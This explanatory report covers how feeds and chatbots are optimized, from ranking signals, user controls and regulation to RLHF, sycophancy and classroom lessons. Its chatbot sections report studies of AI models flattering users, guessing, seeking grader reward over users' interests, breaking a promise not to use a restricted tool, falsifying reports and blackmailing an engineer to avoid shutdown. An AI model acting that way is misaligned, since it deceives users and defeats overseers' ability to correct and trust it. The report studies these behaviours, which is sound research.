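The operator pays for the labels and the engineering, which can take months or years for each problem. Designers also have to notice a problem before they can fix it, so they tend to fix what bothers them and the people they know. Fixing one problem can cause another. Optimizing for time spent instead of clicks, for example, may reduce clickbait but make an app harder to put down. A classifier's mistakes can also fall on particular groups. Stray and colleagues cite evidence that software for detecting toxic comments misjudges some comments in ways biased by race and gender, so the people who wrote them lose readers.

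### Ratings and surveys

*What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) summarizes a workshop of 18 people from seven large platforms, three universities and a research institute. Most of the platforms gave substantial weight to quality scores, which rate an item the same way for every viewer. Google pays people to rate search results, for example, and LinkedIn predicts whether a post shares "knowledge and advice".

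Facebook tested its quality scores by leaving some of them out of the ranking for a randomly chosen group of users. After a month, these users were seeing about 0.4% more posts. After two years, they were less active than other users. Companies usually test a change for only one or two weeks, so a team relying on such a test would have concluded that the scores were bad for business.

Surveys can pick up what quality scores miss, because two people may want different things from the same post. Platforms ask questions like "Is this post worth your time?" about a random sample of posts. Random sampling helps because a small minority of users produces most of the likes and replies. Five of the seven platforms at the workshop already used such surveys.

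Platforms can't rank posts directly from users' survey answers. They ask about only a tiny fraction of the posts users see, and users can rate a post only after seeing it, whereas platforms must score every candidate before showing it. Companies therefore train a model on the answers they have and use it to predict the rest, as YouTube does with its star ratings.

These predictions are poor. One platform reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers. If both follow bell curves, then for two posts picked at random, the one with the higher prediction would get the higher rating only about 56% of the time. But a feed chooses a few posts out of hundreds, and the 2% of candidates with the highest predictions would have true ratings averaging almost half a standard deviation above those of a typical candidate. That gain is worthwhile, provided that the model is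 about equally good for all kinds of post. Several platforms found that their models worked less well for some kinds, and that they might need to collect more answers about some subjects.

In a 15-day test in 2020, Facebook added predicted answers to the "worth your time" question to its ranking of political posts, and views of misinformation fell 12%. Several platforms told the workshop that at least one of their survey models was correlated with people staying on the platform longer, but Cunningham and colleagues know of no clear public evidence for this.

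The operator has a lot of influence over the answer because it chooses the question. "Do you like this post?" and "Is this post good for the world?" can produce quite different rankings. A company can also try out wordings until it finds an innocuous question whose answers justify a change it already wanted to make. Former Facebook employees have said that the company chose the "good for the world" question because the answers matched its other measures of misinformation. That may have been a good decision, but the company made it rather than its users.

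Stray and colleagues suggest a survey that comes closer to measuring users' considered judgement. The platform would show people a summary of what they had watched over the past month, give them time to think about it, and then ask how well it matched their goals. This would take more effort than tapping a star, so fewer users would answer, and the model would have to predict even more of the responses.

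### Telling the algorithm what you want

Users can also tell some platforms what they want to see. Since December 2025, Instagram has offered Your Algorithm for Reels, its short videos. This control lists the topics Instagram has inferred that a user likes and lets them add or remove topics. In June 2026, Meta extended it to the main feed and the Explore page (Sunil, 2026, *Meta launches ‘Your Algorithm’ on Facebook, giving users more control over recommendations*). The Facebook version, launched in October 2026, accepts written requests, may respond with follow-up questions, and can change recommendations within the same session. TikTok has topic settings and keyword filters, though it warns that the topic settings don't remove a subject entirely.

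Meta takes some commercial risk by offering these controls. Social Media Today points out that AI recommendations now drive all the growth in engagement on Meta's apps, so usage could fall if many people changed their recommendations. Meta also limits what users can change. For example, Engadget's *Instagram wants you to personalize your Reels algorithm for 2026* notes that they can't ask for fewer ads.

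The risk is probably small, because few people use controls. Most platforms at the 2024 workshop said that only a few percent of their users used any control other than following accounts. Defaults have far more effect. According to an internal Meta document from 2021, 0.72% of Instagram users hid the number of likes on posts when they had to opt in, while 35% kept it hidden when that was the default. Written requests may be easier than menus, but some people at the workshop doubted that users who won't press a button would write a sentence.

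Even so, a few people's instructions can improve the feed for everyone. Facebook users gave negative reactions only about 0.5% as often as positive ones, but Facebook trained a model on signals such as people closing a post with the X in its corner. When it added the model's predictions to the ranking, scores on the "worth your time" survey rose by 3.3% and inflammatory viral content fell by 8 to 10%. People can abuse this influence, for example by coordinating to report an opponent's posts, so some platforms cap the effect of reports.

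### When an instruction and a habit disagree

Suppose Ana writes "no more celebrity quarrels" on Monday. On Thursday one gets through, and she watches it for nine minutes. She may have changed her mind, or this may be the habit she wanted help with.

Meta combines written instructions with its existing signals, so her nine minutes may count against her request. The effects of its controls also tend to wear off. Hutchinson (2026) reports in *Meta publishes explainer on Your Algorithm controls* that Facebook gives a newly added interest extra weight only for a limited period. When Facebook introduced "show more" and "show less" buttons in 2022, the South China Morning Post reported that each press would probably affect the feed for 30 to 60 days.

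Trattner (2026), in *You've Changed. Shouldn't Your Algorithm?*, argues that an explicit request to pause or remove a topic should last for a stated time unless the user deliberately changes it. The system could still adjust its response to a vaguer request for "less" based on the user's behaviour. He gives the example of someone who reads about an illness for two weeks while a friend waits for test results. The results are reassuring, but the feed keeps showing material about the illness. I think Trattner is right, because Ana had to stop and think to write her instruction, but didn't have to do so to keep watching. A stated end date also addresses the main objection, that people forget old instructions that no longer suit them.

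Without such a rule, people have to steer the system through their behaviour. Shirali (2025), in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, works out how far ahead they would need to think to do this. Like Kleinberg and colleagues, he models each person as having a reflective and an impulsive self, but in his model the reflective self decides whether to start an item and the impulsive self decides how long to stay. The algorithm maximizes viewing time and learns about people from what they start.

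Suppose a bicycle lesson is worth 5 to Ana and holds her for four minutes, while a clip of quarrels is worth 4 and holds her for nine. So many other viewers love quarrels that the app shows them by default. If Ana watches whatever appears, she gets 4 each time. If she refuses the first clip of quarrels, she gets nothing from it, but the app learns what kind of viewer she is and shows her lessons from then on. Over five clips, refusing brings 0 + 4 × 5 = 20, and watching the quarrels brings 5 × 4 = 20. Refusing therefore pays only if she looks more than five clips ahead, counting the current one. In general, her horizon has to be longer than

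value of lesson / (value of lesson − value of quarrels)

Shirali then adds a button that takes a little effort to press. Ana can use it to tell the app that she is a bicycle person, so she no longer has to refuse every clip of quarrels. She can start up to about four in nine of them, because at nine minutes each they would then average four minutes of viewing per clip offered, no more than a lesson would bring. The table shows the horizon she needs if the effort of pressing the button is set at 0.1.

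| Value of the quarrels to Ana | Horizon without a button | Horizon with a button |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.7 clips | 1.4 clips |
| 4 | 5 clips | 3.3 clips |
| 4.5 | 10 clips | 6.2 clips |

Ana's burden is heaviest when the tempting clip is nearly as good as the better one, though she also loses less by giving in. Shirali assumes that people know what each item is worth to them and that the algorithm can predict how each type of user behaves, so the exact numbers mean little for a real feed. The model does show that a button works only if the user's viewing changes too. The app stops showing quarrels because Ana refuses enough of them that lessons bring in more viewing time. If she pressed the button but still started every clip of quarrels, an app that maximized viewing time would have no reason to stop showing them.

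### Users who rate for one another

People also try to change what others see. *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata, 2026) reports a survey in which 32 of 100 users of recommendation platforms had deliberately interacted with something, or avoided it, to influence other people's feeds. Readers on TikTok, for example, have organized to boost books by marginalized authors.

This can work because many recommender systems predict one person's taste from other people's ratings, using only the strongest patterns in a large table of those ratings. Suppose 90 readers give a thriller 5 and a poetry book 0, and 10 readers do the opposite. The standard measure of a pattern's strength, its singular value, is about 47 for the thriller fans and 16 for the poetry fans. If the system has only enough data to learn patterns stronger than 20, it misses the poetry fans' pattern and has no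 basis for recommending poetry to them.

Suppose 30 of the thriller fans agree to give the poetry book a 3. The strength of the second pattern rises to just over 20, so the system learns it and recommends poetry to the 10 people who want it. The 30 thriller fans still get thrillers, because they rated the thriller higher. If they had given the poetry book only a 2, the pattern would have stayed below 20. If they had rated it above the thriller, the system would have treated them as poetry fans.

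Fedorova and colleagues proved a more general version of this result and tested it on data from Goodreads, a site where readers record and rate books. They trained a language model to recommend young-adult books, then retrained it on data in which 80% of the readers who mainly liked bestsellers had each added one of ten niche books and some earlier work by the niche authors. Recommendations for the niche readers improved significantly, and overall accuracy hardly changed.

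The volunteers have to record interest in things they don't much care for, and the platform may benefit from the protest because it gets more engagement. But getting 80% of bestseller readers to cooperate is unrealistic, and the volunteers need to know roughly how much to exaggerate their interest. Bots or organized groups could also use coordinated ratings to bury a book.

### What the law requires

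The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to offer a feed without profiling. Platforms that offer several ways of ordering a feed must also make the choice directly accessible. Trattner notes that the Act contains no general right to reset one's recommendations. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines on protecting minors recommend complete, permanent resets and say that user feedback should have lasting effects. The guidelines are voluntary, but the Commission considers them when judging whether a platform has met its duties under the Act.

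A right to opt out helps only those who use it, and research on Twitter in 2022 estimated that between 1 and 10% of users opted out of the ranked feed. Australia's draft Digital Duty of Care law, on which the government was consulting in September 2026, would require platforms to prompt people to turn ranking off. More people would turn it off if prompted than if they had to find a hidden setting, but fewer than if it were off by default.

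Meta's own 2020 experiments are a reason to ask for the data behind Mosseri's warning that engagement on Instagram can fall by half. Over three months, time spent fell by 20% on Facebook and only 10% on Instagram, though time spent isn't the same as engagement, and Instagram has changed since then. Mosseri also complains about how much brands and publishers post. Constantin replies that they post so much because the ranked feed rewarded them for it, though they won't necessarily stop when someone turns the ranking off.

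The 2020 experiments suggest a more serious drawback. The share of posts from untrustworthy sources rose by 70% in Facebook's chronological feed and by 20% in Instagram's, probably because the ordinary ranking used quality scores as well as predicted engagement. A law could avoid this by letting people turn off personal profiling while keeping the quality scores, but the operator would still decide what counts as quality.

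The law on addictive design is less settled. The European Commission is still preparing a Digital Fairness Act, which may add rules on unfair personalization. In 2024, New York and California passed laws to bar platforms from giving minors an "addictive feed" without a parent's consent. New York's SAFE for Kids Act defines such a feed mainly by its use of information about the user or their device. Regulators can check how a feed uses data more easily than whether it is addictive, but the definition also covers a personalized feed that a teenager values and can easily stop using.

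Other cases have gone through the courts, including the 2026 Los Angeles trial over "addiction machines" and Massachusetts's 2023 lawsuit against Meta. The Massachusetts case cites internal documents reporting that young users rarely changed their settings and found it "overwhelming" to try to change their notifications. If that is typical, better controls will do little for the people these laws are mainly meant to protect, and safe defaults matter more. Lawsuits can make such documents public, but they come after the harm has occurred.

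### Who should decide?

One option is to leave the problem to the market. People who dislike a feed can go elsewhere, and Facebook's two-year test suggests that users eventually become somewhat less active when a company ignores quality. Under this approach, no official has to define a good feed. But competition works slowly, especially when people's friends all use the same app, and it gives no say to a resident whose street fills with diverted traffic.

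Another is to let the people affected design the objective together. Stray and colleagues describe a volunteer food-delivery service that did this. Donors, drivers, recipients and staff each helped to build a model of their own preferences, and the models then voted on where each donation should go. They used the Borda rule, which gives points according to how high each voter ranks an option. Suppose four of them rank three food pantries, with 2 points for a first place and 1 for a second:

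| Voter | Nearby pantry | Pantry across town | Distant pantry in the poorest area |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Donor | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Recipient | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Staff member | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Total | 3 | 5 | 4 |

The pantry across town wins because nobody ranks it last, even though the distant one has more first-place rankings. The service's designers reported that the new system distributed food better and that people saw it as fairer. But it took everyone involved a lot of work, and a platform with a billion users would have to choose representatives. Someone also has to decide how many votes drivers and recipients each get, which can settle the result in advance.

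Legislatures have the best claim to settle such conflicts because they answer to non-users of the system as well as users. But they are slow, and a rule that suits most people will be wrong for some, so law is a poor way to decide how many celebrity quarrels Ana should see. She bears nearly all the consequences, so her deliberate instruction should prevail, and the law need only make the operator honour it. Neither a driver nor a navigation company can consent on behalf of a village, so the public has to set the limit on traffic through it. France tried to do this with its decree to keep apps from sending heavy through traffic down secondary roads.

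## Does a chatbot trained on people's approval serve them?

A feed picks from posts that other people wrote, so an operator can change its objective by changing a ranking formula. A chatbot composes its own answers, and its makers shape most of its behaviour in training. People's approval is one of the main things they train it on.

### From comparisons to answers

Suppose Ana pastes her plan for a bicycle repair shop into a chatbot and asks whether to leave her job. The chatbot could call the plan inspired, or it could point out that the rent would eat most of her takings. Which reply she gets depends partly on how the company trained the language model behind the chatbot, typically in four steps:

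1. The company trains a model to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of writing.
2. It trains the model further on good answers to sample questions. People write some of these answers and existing models write others.
3. People, or other models, compare pairs of answers to the same question. The company trains a second model, the *reward model*, to predict which answer will win.
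4. The chatbot answers many questions, the reward model scores the answers, and the training software adjusts the chatbot to make high-scoring answers more likely. This step is called *reinforcement learning*.

A common kind of reward model gives each answer a score *r* and learns the scores that best fit this rule:

chance that answer 1 beats answer 2 = 1/(1 + *e*^(*r*₂ − *r*₁))

If 60 out of 100 raters prefer the praise for Ana's plan, the praise ends up scoring about 0.41 more than the criticism.

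The fourth step can turn that modest majority in favor of praise into a habit of praising. Developers usually penalize the chatbot for straying too far from the model produced by step 2, and the penalty has weight *β*. In theory, training multiplies the odds of praise over criticism by *e*^(0.41/*β*). Suppose the chatbot would have praised the plan one time in five after step 2.

| Weight of the penalty (*β*) | Chance of praise after step 4 |
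|---|---|
| 1 | 27% |
| 0.2 | 65% |
| 0.1 | 94% |

In the last row, users get the criticism about one time in fifteen, although 40% of the raters preferred it.

Approval is still useful evidence, because people can usually tell whether a recipe makes sense or a program runs. But the raters judge an answer as soon as they read it, and few of them could check Ana's rent. She finds out a year later whether the advice was good, and nobody is collecting ratings then.

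### The update that OpenAI withdrew

In April 2025 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released an update to its GPT-4o model and withdrew it within days. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Researchers call this tendency to please *sycophancy*.

OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, including whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The weights of these signals matter much as the weights in a feed's formula do. The update added a signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened its main signal, which had been keeping flattery in check.

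Each change had looked beneficial on its own. To see how that can happen, suppose criticism of Ana's plan scores 0.20 more than praise, and each of two changes adds 0.12 to the score for praise. Either change alone leaves criticism ahead by 0.08, but together they put praise ahead by 0.04.

OpenAI's checks before the launch mostly looked good. In an A/B test, the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt something was slightly off, but no pre-launch test specifically measured sycophancy. OpenAI trusted the users' reactions and finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it could see the problem. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

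OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, so it is not certain how much the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings contributed. In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company blamed too much attention to "short-term feedback". That fits the A/B test, which correctly measured that people liked the new version but could not show whether it was good for them. OpenAI promised to block future launches over problems with a model's behaviour even when A/B tests look good. This lets experts overrule the launch metric, though someone has to be willing to do so when the numbers are favourable.

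Developers can now measure sycophancy with public tests and have had some success in reducing it. In Chen, Wen and Kirchner's *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), AI agents devised training methods against ten kinds of misbehaviour, including sycophancy. The best methods significantly reduced the misbehaviour, worked on tests that the agents had not trained against, and outperformed methods from 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and ran the fellowship behind the study, cautions that such tests are only proxies for real use. The study also did not test whether the improvements survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. This is a serious gap because GPT-4o became more sycophantic when OpenAI changed training that had previously kept the problem in check.

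### Why chatbots guess

Even a grader that checks every fact can encourage the wrong behaviour. Suppose a test gives a model one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a chance *p* of being right earns *p* points on average, so guessing always beats admitting ignorance. If each wrong answer costs *k* points, guessing pays only when

*p* > *k*/(1 + *k*)

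With a penalty of one point, the model should answer only if it is more likely to be right than wrong.

Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, asks them factual questions on many subjects. Its *guessing rate* (the firm calls it a hallucination rate) measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it could have admitted that it didn't know. The table shows results from the firm's *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026).

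| Model | Right answers | Guessing rate | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | 48% | 4% | 46 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (Google) | 58% | 11% | 54 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | about 65% | 50% | 48 |

The 65% is an inference from the two Gemini scores, which fit a rule that subtracts the percentage of wrong answers from the percentage of right ones. By that rule, Opus 5.5 needs about 65% right answers to score 48. It would rank first by right answers alone, but it falls well behind Carbon when wrong answers are subtracted.

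OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra also had a guessing rate of 50% in October. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 59% in November, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol reached 55%. Yet GPT-6.2 Astra had the second-highest share of right answers of any model. A buyer who looked only at accuracy would not learn that it guesses wrongly on more than half of the questions it can't answer.

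The scoring rules used in training may explain some of these differences, but the test results can't show how much. The lowest guessing rate also isn't always best for the user. Someone trying to identify a half-remembered film would rather have a guess, as long as the chatbot says it is one, while someone asking about a medicine's dose would probably prefer "I don't know".

### When a model learns a different goal

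The problems so far come from what the grader rewards, but a model can also learn something other than what its training rewarded, because training only makes some behaviours more likely than others. In one experiment, researchers rewarded a game-playing agent for collecting a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. The agent learned to run to the right. As long as the coin stays there, running right earns the same reward as looking for the coin.

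The grader's approval can replace the intended goal in the same way. If a grader always rewards what users want, a model that tries to please the grader gives the same answers as one that tries to help users. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), from OpenAI and the safety lab Apollo Research, calls the first kind of model *reward-seeking* and presents a way to tell the two apart.

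They trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company style guides. In the first copy's documents, graders prefer one style of Python code and users prefer another. In the second copy's documents, the preferences are the other way round. The researchers then gave both copies ordinary programming tasks and calculated

grader gap = how often the first copy uses the graders' style − how often the second copy uses that same style

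The gap is negative for a model that follows users and positive for one that seeks reward. Documents about only the graders would not have been enough to tell the two apart, because a model that follows users might also adopt the graders' style, assuming that users like it too.

The researchers applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different stages of one training run. On average across 14 programming tests, later versions sided more with the grader, against both users and OpenAI's leadership, though this trend was stronger on some tests than on others. When the documents set users against the leadership, with no grader involved, the gap changed comparatively little.

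Another test, on honesty, required the model to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool that it needed to finish its task. One copy's documents claimed that graders reward finished tasks while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other copy's documents claimed the reverse.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when graders reward finished tasks | Broke the promise when graders reward honesty |
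|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

A company that ran only the test in the last column would conclude that further training had made the model more honest. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account of the same study, reports a similar pattern on a test in which the model could falsify regulatory reports.

These versions of o3 had no safety training, so the percentages don't describe the model OpenAI released. The method seems sound, since on short Python tasks it correctly identified which party the researchers had deliberately trained a model to please. It is less clear exactly what a reward-seeking model pursues. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that several similar motives are at least about as plausible and carry different risks.

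Reward-seeking may also be hard to train away. If a developer penalizes a model for breaking promises, the model may learn only that this grader marks down broken promises. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz sees signs of reward-seeking in a current model, GPT-6.2 Astra. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026), he writes that it seems very good at pursuing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may not be what the user meant. This is one user's impression, which the o3 method could test.

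### Training for character

Some developers hope to avoid the problem by teaching a model why some actions are better than others. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues tried this on older Claude models at Anthropic (*Teaching Claude Why*, 2026). They placed the models in invented dilemmas where, for example, a model could avoid being shut down by blackmailing an engineer. The table shows how often Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved across three such tests.

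| Extra training | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Examples of a model behaving well in similar dilemmas | 15% |
| Similar examples in which the model also explains its values | 3% |
| Examples of a model advising *users* who face dilemmas | about 1% |

The advice in the last row least resembled the tests, and it improved the model's behaviour most on a separate, broader audit. Training directly on cases like the tests reduced the misbehaviour that the tests could detect but did not improve results on separate audits. This could leave a developer worse off, because the tests would no longer reveal a problem that was still there.

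When the researchers used scores from Anthropic's own model of people's preferences to choose examples of good behaviour, the results were even worse than the 15% in the table, which came from examples chosen by a language model that checked whether the AI had behaved well. They think the preference model's scores were a poor measure of good behaviour in these dilemmas.

The last step made the most difference to the advice. In it, Claude rewrote each answer to fit its *constitution*, Anthropic's document on how Claude should behave and why. Without that step, the misbehaviour rate was 19%. The method therefore replaces the raters' approval with principles that the company chose. That may well be an improvement, since a document can require honesty that raters would mark down, but the experiments measured sabotage and blackmail, not whether users got better advice.

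Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, cautions that such training often generalizes poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey, whose team at Anthropic studies what happens inside models, adds that newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Developers will therefore learn less about why a model behaved well from reading its written reasoning.

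### What the operator gains

A chatbot's operator pays for computing every time someone asks a question, so its incentives depend on how it makes money. If it charges a flat monthly fee, it wants Ana to renew, but each extra question she asks costs it money. If it charges by the amount of text, it earns more from longer answers. If it sells advertising, it can gain from every further exchange, as a feed's operator does, and from answers that favour its advertisers. Google's founders worried about hidden bias in lists of search results, but a chatbot that recommends a single bicycle lamp gives Ana no other results to compare it with.

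According to OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o update, its A/B tests before a launch track thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between pairs of answers, and "usage patterns", which it doesn't define. If usage patterns include the length of conversations, a chatbot that settles Ana's question in one reply could look worse than one that needs five.

Operators can also save money by having software decide which model answers. GPT-6.2 Astra costs $8 per million tokens (short pieces of text) that it reads and $40 per million that it writes, four times as much as GPT-6.2 Sol. GitHub's Copilot Fusion divides programming work between models from Anthropic and OpenAI. According to Artificial Analysis, it scored two points below Claude Opus 5.5 on a coding index at half the cost per task. Many customers would accept a slightly lower score for that saving.

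A simple version of such software would use the stronger model only when

expected gain in quality > *λ* × extra cost

where *λ* is a number that the operator picks. Suppose the stronger model would raise the chance of a good answer from 0.90 to 0.95 and cost 3 cents more. With *λ* at 0.01 per cent spent, the gain of 0.05 exceeds 0.03 and Ana gets the stronger model. With *λ* at 0.02 it falls short of 0.06 and she gets the cheaper one. She might not mind when she is asking about lamps, but she would want the better answer about her savings. And if the software learned what counts as quality from thumbs, a cheap answer that flattered her would look like a bargain.

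Mowshowitz reports that after the launch of GPT-6.2, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had more work to do on making its models "nice to work with" and would prioritize it. Users have good reason to want this. Most of the reactions Mowshowitz collected were negative, and a brilliant model is of limited use if it misunderstands the request. But the people who tested the flattering GPT-4o probably found it nice to work with too. OpenAI could check whether a model that is nice to work with also serves its users by asking some of them again, a month later, whether its advice had turned out well.

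## How can school students be taught to ask what a system is optimizing?

Children who use feeds and chatbots can ask what these systems maximize years before they could read a ranking formula. Payne (2019), in *An Ethics of Artificial Intelligence Curriculum for Middle School Students*, provides about 13 hours of lessons on this and related questions for American grades 5 to 8, roughly ages 10 to 14. Most of the activities need only paper. Payne developed the lessons at the MIT Media Lab, and others have translated them into German, Korean and, in part, Portuguese.

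### The best sandwich

The teacher explains that an algorithm is like a recipe, with inputs, steps that change them, and an output. Students then spend five to ten minutes writing an algorithm for the "best" peanut butter and jelly sandwich and compare it with a partner's. Next they fill in the title "How to make the ____ sandwich" without using the word "best". Most choose something like "tastiest". But a student who included putting the jars away was optimizing for tidiness, and one who cut the bread into stars was optimizing for looks.

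The teacher then asks what Google's search engine optimizes for. Students who answer "the best results" have to replace "best" again. The teacher can search for "pizza place" or "news" in a signed-in browser and in a private window, and ask why the results differ.

Everyday AI's *Algorithms as Opinions*, a later MIT version, fits the lesson into 50 minutes:

| Minutes | What the class does |
|---|---|
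| 10 | Learns what an algorithm is and starts a recipe together |
| 10 | Writes recipes for the "best" sandwich |
| 10 | Shares them and learns the word "optimize" |
| 10 | Lists five goals for the sandwich and five people who care about it |
| 10 | Discusses which people share which goals, then answers a short quiz |

Teachers can swap the sandwich for a dish that means more to their class, and they don't need to correct how students write the steps, because the lesson is about goals rather than code.

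Everyday AI has teachers explain that a recipe can be optimized for only one goal. This simplification is reasonable for a first lesson, but most feeds combine several predictions in a weighted score. A teacher can correct it later by asking students for a sandwich that is both tasty and cheap, and then how much more they would pay for better jam.

### The ethical matrix

In the next lesson, students decide whose goals should count. They list five to ten people who care about the sandwich, usually starting with themselves, their parents and the dentist. If they get stuck, the teacher asks where the food comes from, which brings in grocers, farmers and truck drivers. Students then draw a grid called an *ethical matrix*, which Payne adapted from Cathy O'Neil's work. Each row is a stakeholder and each column is something a stakeholder might value. Students mark the squares where a stakeholder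 cares about a value, explain their marks, and write a goal for the algorithm below the grid.

Students start with a grid of one stakeholder and one value and work up to five of each. The teacher asks them whether choosing a goal got easier or harder as the grid grew, and whether a grid with only themselves as stakeholders was fair.

Later, students fill in a matrix for YouTube's recommender system. A group's matrix might look like this, with a plus where a stakeholder wants something and a minus where they want less of it. Payne's worksheet doesn't use minuses, but adding them makes conflicts easier to see.

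| | Long viewing | Viewers glad they watched | Unknown creators get seen | Nothing unsuitable for children |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Viewer aged 12 | | + | | |
| Parent | − | + | | + |
| Maker of bicycle lessons | + | + | + | |
| Advertiser | + | | | + |
| YouTube | + | + | | + |

"Viewers glad they watched" has four pluses, the most of any goal, so the group might choose it. But if someone adds a second advertiser and a shareholder, long viewing gets five. The marks also don't show how much each person cares. Only the bicycle teacher wants unknown creators to get seen, but her income may depend on it. Students therefore have to argue for a goal rather than just count the marks. Payne suggests asking students what would help them decide, such as having the stakeholders in the room.

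### Redesigning YouTube

Before the redesign, students spend half an hour looking for algorithms on YouTube. For each one, they write down what data it uses, what it is trying to learn and what it is optimizing for. According to Payne's answer key, the autoplay algorithm tries to learn which video a user will want next, and it optimizes for videos watched and for keeping users on the site. Answering the last two questions separately prepares students to distinguish a model's training target from the purpose its predictions serve.

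The answer key is less well supported by evidence. It lists the goal of YouTube's recommendations as clicks, and therefore advertisements seen, although YouTube had used watch time since 2012. A teacher could add a column headed "How do we know?" and accept "we're guessing" as an answer.

The redesign takes about four hours and has seven steps:

1. List at least ten stakeholders in YouTube's recommender.
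2. Write down two things that each of them values.
3. Fill in a matrix.
4. Choose a goal for the new algorithm and explain the choice.
5. Describe the data needed to teach the algorithm to meet that goal.
6. List the features that the new YouTube will have.
7. Build a paper model showing the recommendations, comments and search results.

The fifth step is the hardest to do well. A group that wants viewers to be glad they watched can't measure this from viewing histories alone. It might decide to ask viewers the next day, and then notice that many won't answer.

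MIT STEP Lab offers a 45-minute version of the project, with 15 minutes for discussing YouTube's existing algorithm and 15 for the redesign. That is enough time to choose a goal but hardly enough to work out its consequences. The lab has not written a marking scheme. A simple one could give credit for data that would show whether the new algorithm meets its goal.

### Attacking a goal, including your own

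Payne's worksheets don't ask students how their new goal might go wrong. MediaSmarts' *How to Train Your Algorithm*, a Canadian lesson for grade 9 (about age 14), covers this question more fully. Students learn about goals such as watch time, engagement and daily use, and rank them by how much a video app seems to pursue each. They then act as a "red team", a group that looks for weaknesses, and list the harm each goal could do.

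MediaSmarts supplies examples for classes that run out of ideas. When YouTube optimized for watch time, videos got longer and longer. When Snapchat optimized for daily use, some people spent an hour a day sending blank pictures to keep up their "Streaks", which count consecutive days of contact. The class then discusses other goals, such as accuracy, civility and variety.

At the end, students design an algorithm for their own app. They choose its goals, decide how much weight to give each one, and pick its inputs. Some inputs are explicit, such as pressing "like", and others are implicit, such as how long someone watches.

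Suppose a group designs a discussion app and gives civility 60% of the weight, accuracy 30% and daily use 10%. Another group could play the red team again. It might point out that software could rate a polite lie above a blunt correction, or that people would learn to post empty compliments. The designers may discover that even a goal nobody objects to can be bad to maximize, and they can then change the weights or look for a better measure of civility.

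Teachers who are short of time should check which version they are using. The 75-minute, one-period version introduces recommendations and shows students how to influence their own. The version for two or three periods adds the activity on optimization goals, and only the extended unit includes the red team and the app design.

### Testing a live system

Students can also gather evidence about a real system by auditing it. Kafai and Ottina developed and tried out audits with high school teachers from around the United States, and report that the audits require no advanced coding. According to *The DSA's Blind Spot* (2026), a study of advertising on TikTok, an auditor usually chooses a question first, then invents user profiles and the actions each will take.

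A class might ask whether a video app learns more from likes or from viewing time. Four groups set up new accounts on similar devices and scroll through 50 videos each. The groups differ only in how they treat videos about bicycles. Each group then counts the bicycle videos among the next 20.

| Account | What it does with bicycle videos | Bicycle videos in the next 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Likes them and moves on after three seconds | 3 |
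| 2 | The same as account 1 | 5 |
| 3 | Watches to the end without liking | 9 |
| 4 | The same as account 3 | 11 |

Accounts that behaved identically differed by 2, so a difference of that size means little. The two kinds of account differed by 6 on average, which suggests that watching to the end had a bigger effect. Moving on quickly may also have counted against a video, so the class could add accounts that watch to the end and press "like". None of this would reveal the objective, because an app designed to prolong sessions and one designed to satisfy viewers could both use viewing time.

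Students should write down the date and repeat the test. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) found that the results of earlier audits reproduced poorly and did not stay valid for long. If a second class gets different results, students can discuss whether the app changed or the first result was due to chance.

Many platforms don't admit children under 13, so younger classes need a substitute. *An Educational Tool for Learning about Social Media Tracking, Profiling, and Recommendation* (2024) presents Somekone, an imitation social media feed for classrooms. One child scrolls through pictures while another uses a second device to watch the data the program collects about the first. *An XAI Social Media Platform for Teaching K-12 Students AI-Driven Profiling* (2024) describes using the classroom projector to show the pictures with the most engagement. The teacher could then ask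 whether those are the pictures students would most like to see again.

*Investigating Youth AI Auditing* (2025) found that young participants approached auditing thoughtfully and connected what they saw with school subjects such as history. That is encouraging, but it doesn't show how well they would judge a new system on their own.

### What the evaluations found

Payne tested the curriculum with middle school students but reports no measurements of what they learned. Moss (2023) notes in *Critical Algorithmic Literacy* that earlier studies of related lessons, including DiPaola et al. (2020) and Lee et al. (2021), took place outside regular school hours. Lee and colleagues had middle school students train and test their own models, and concluded that tools for doing this help students understand how machine learning works and how bias gets into it. Students who come to extra sessions may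 be keener than an ordinary class, and even those who understand how a model learns may not ask what it is for.

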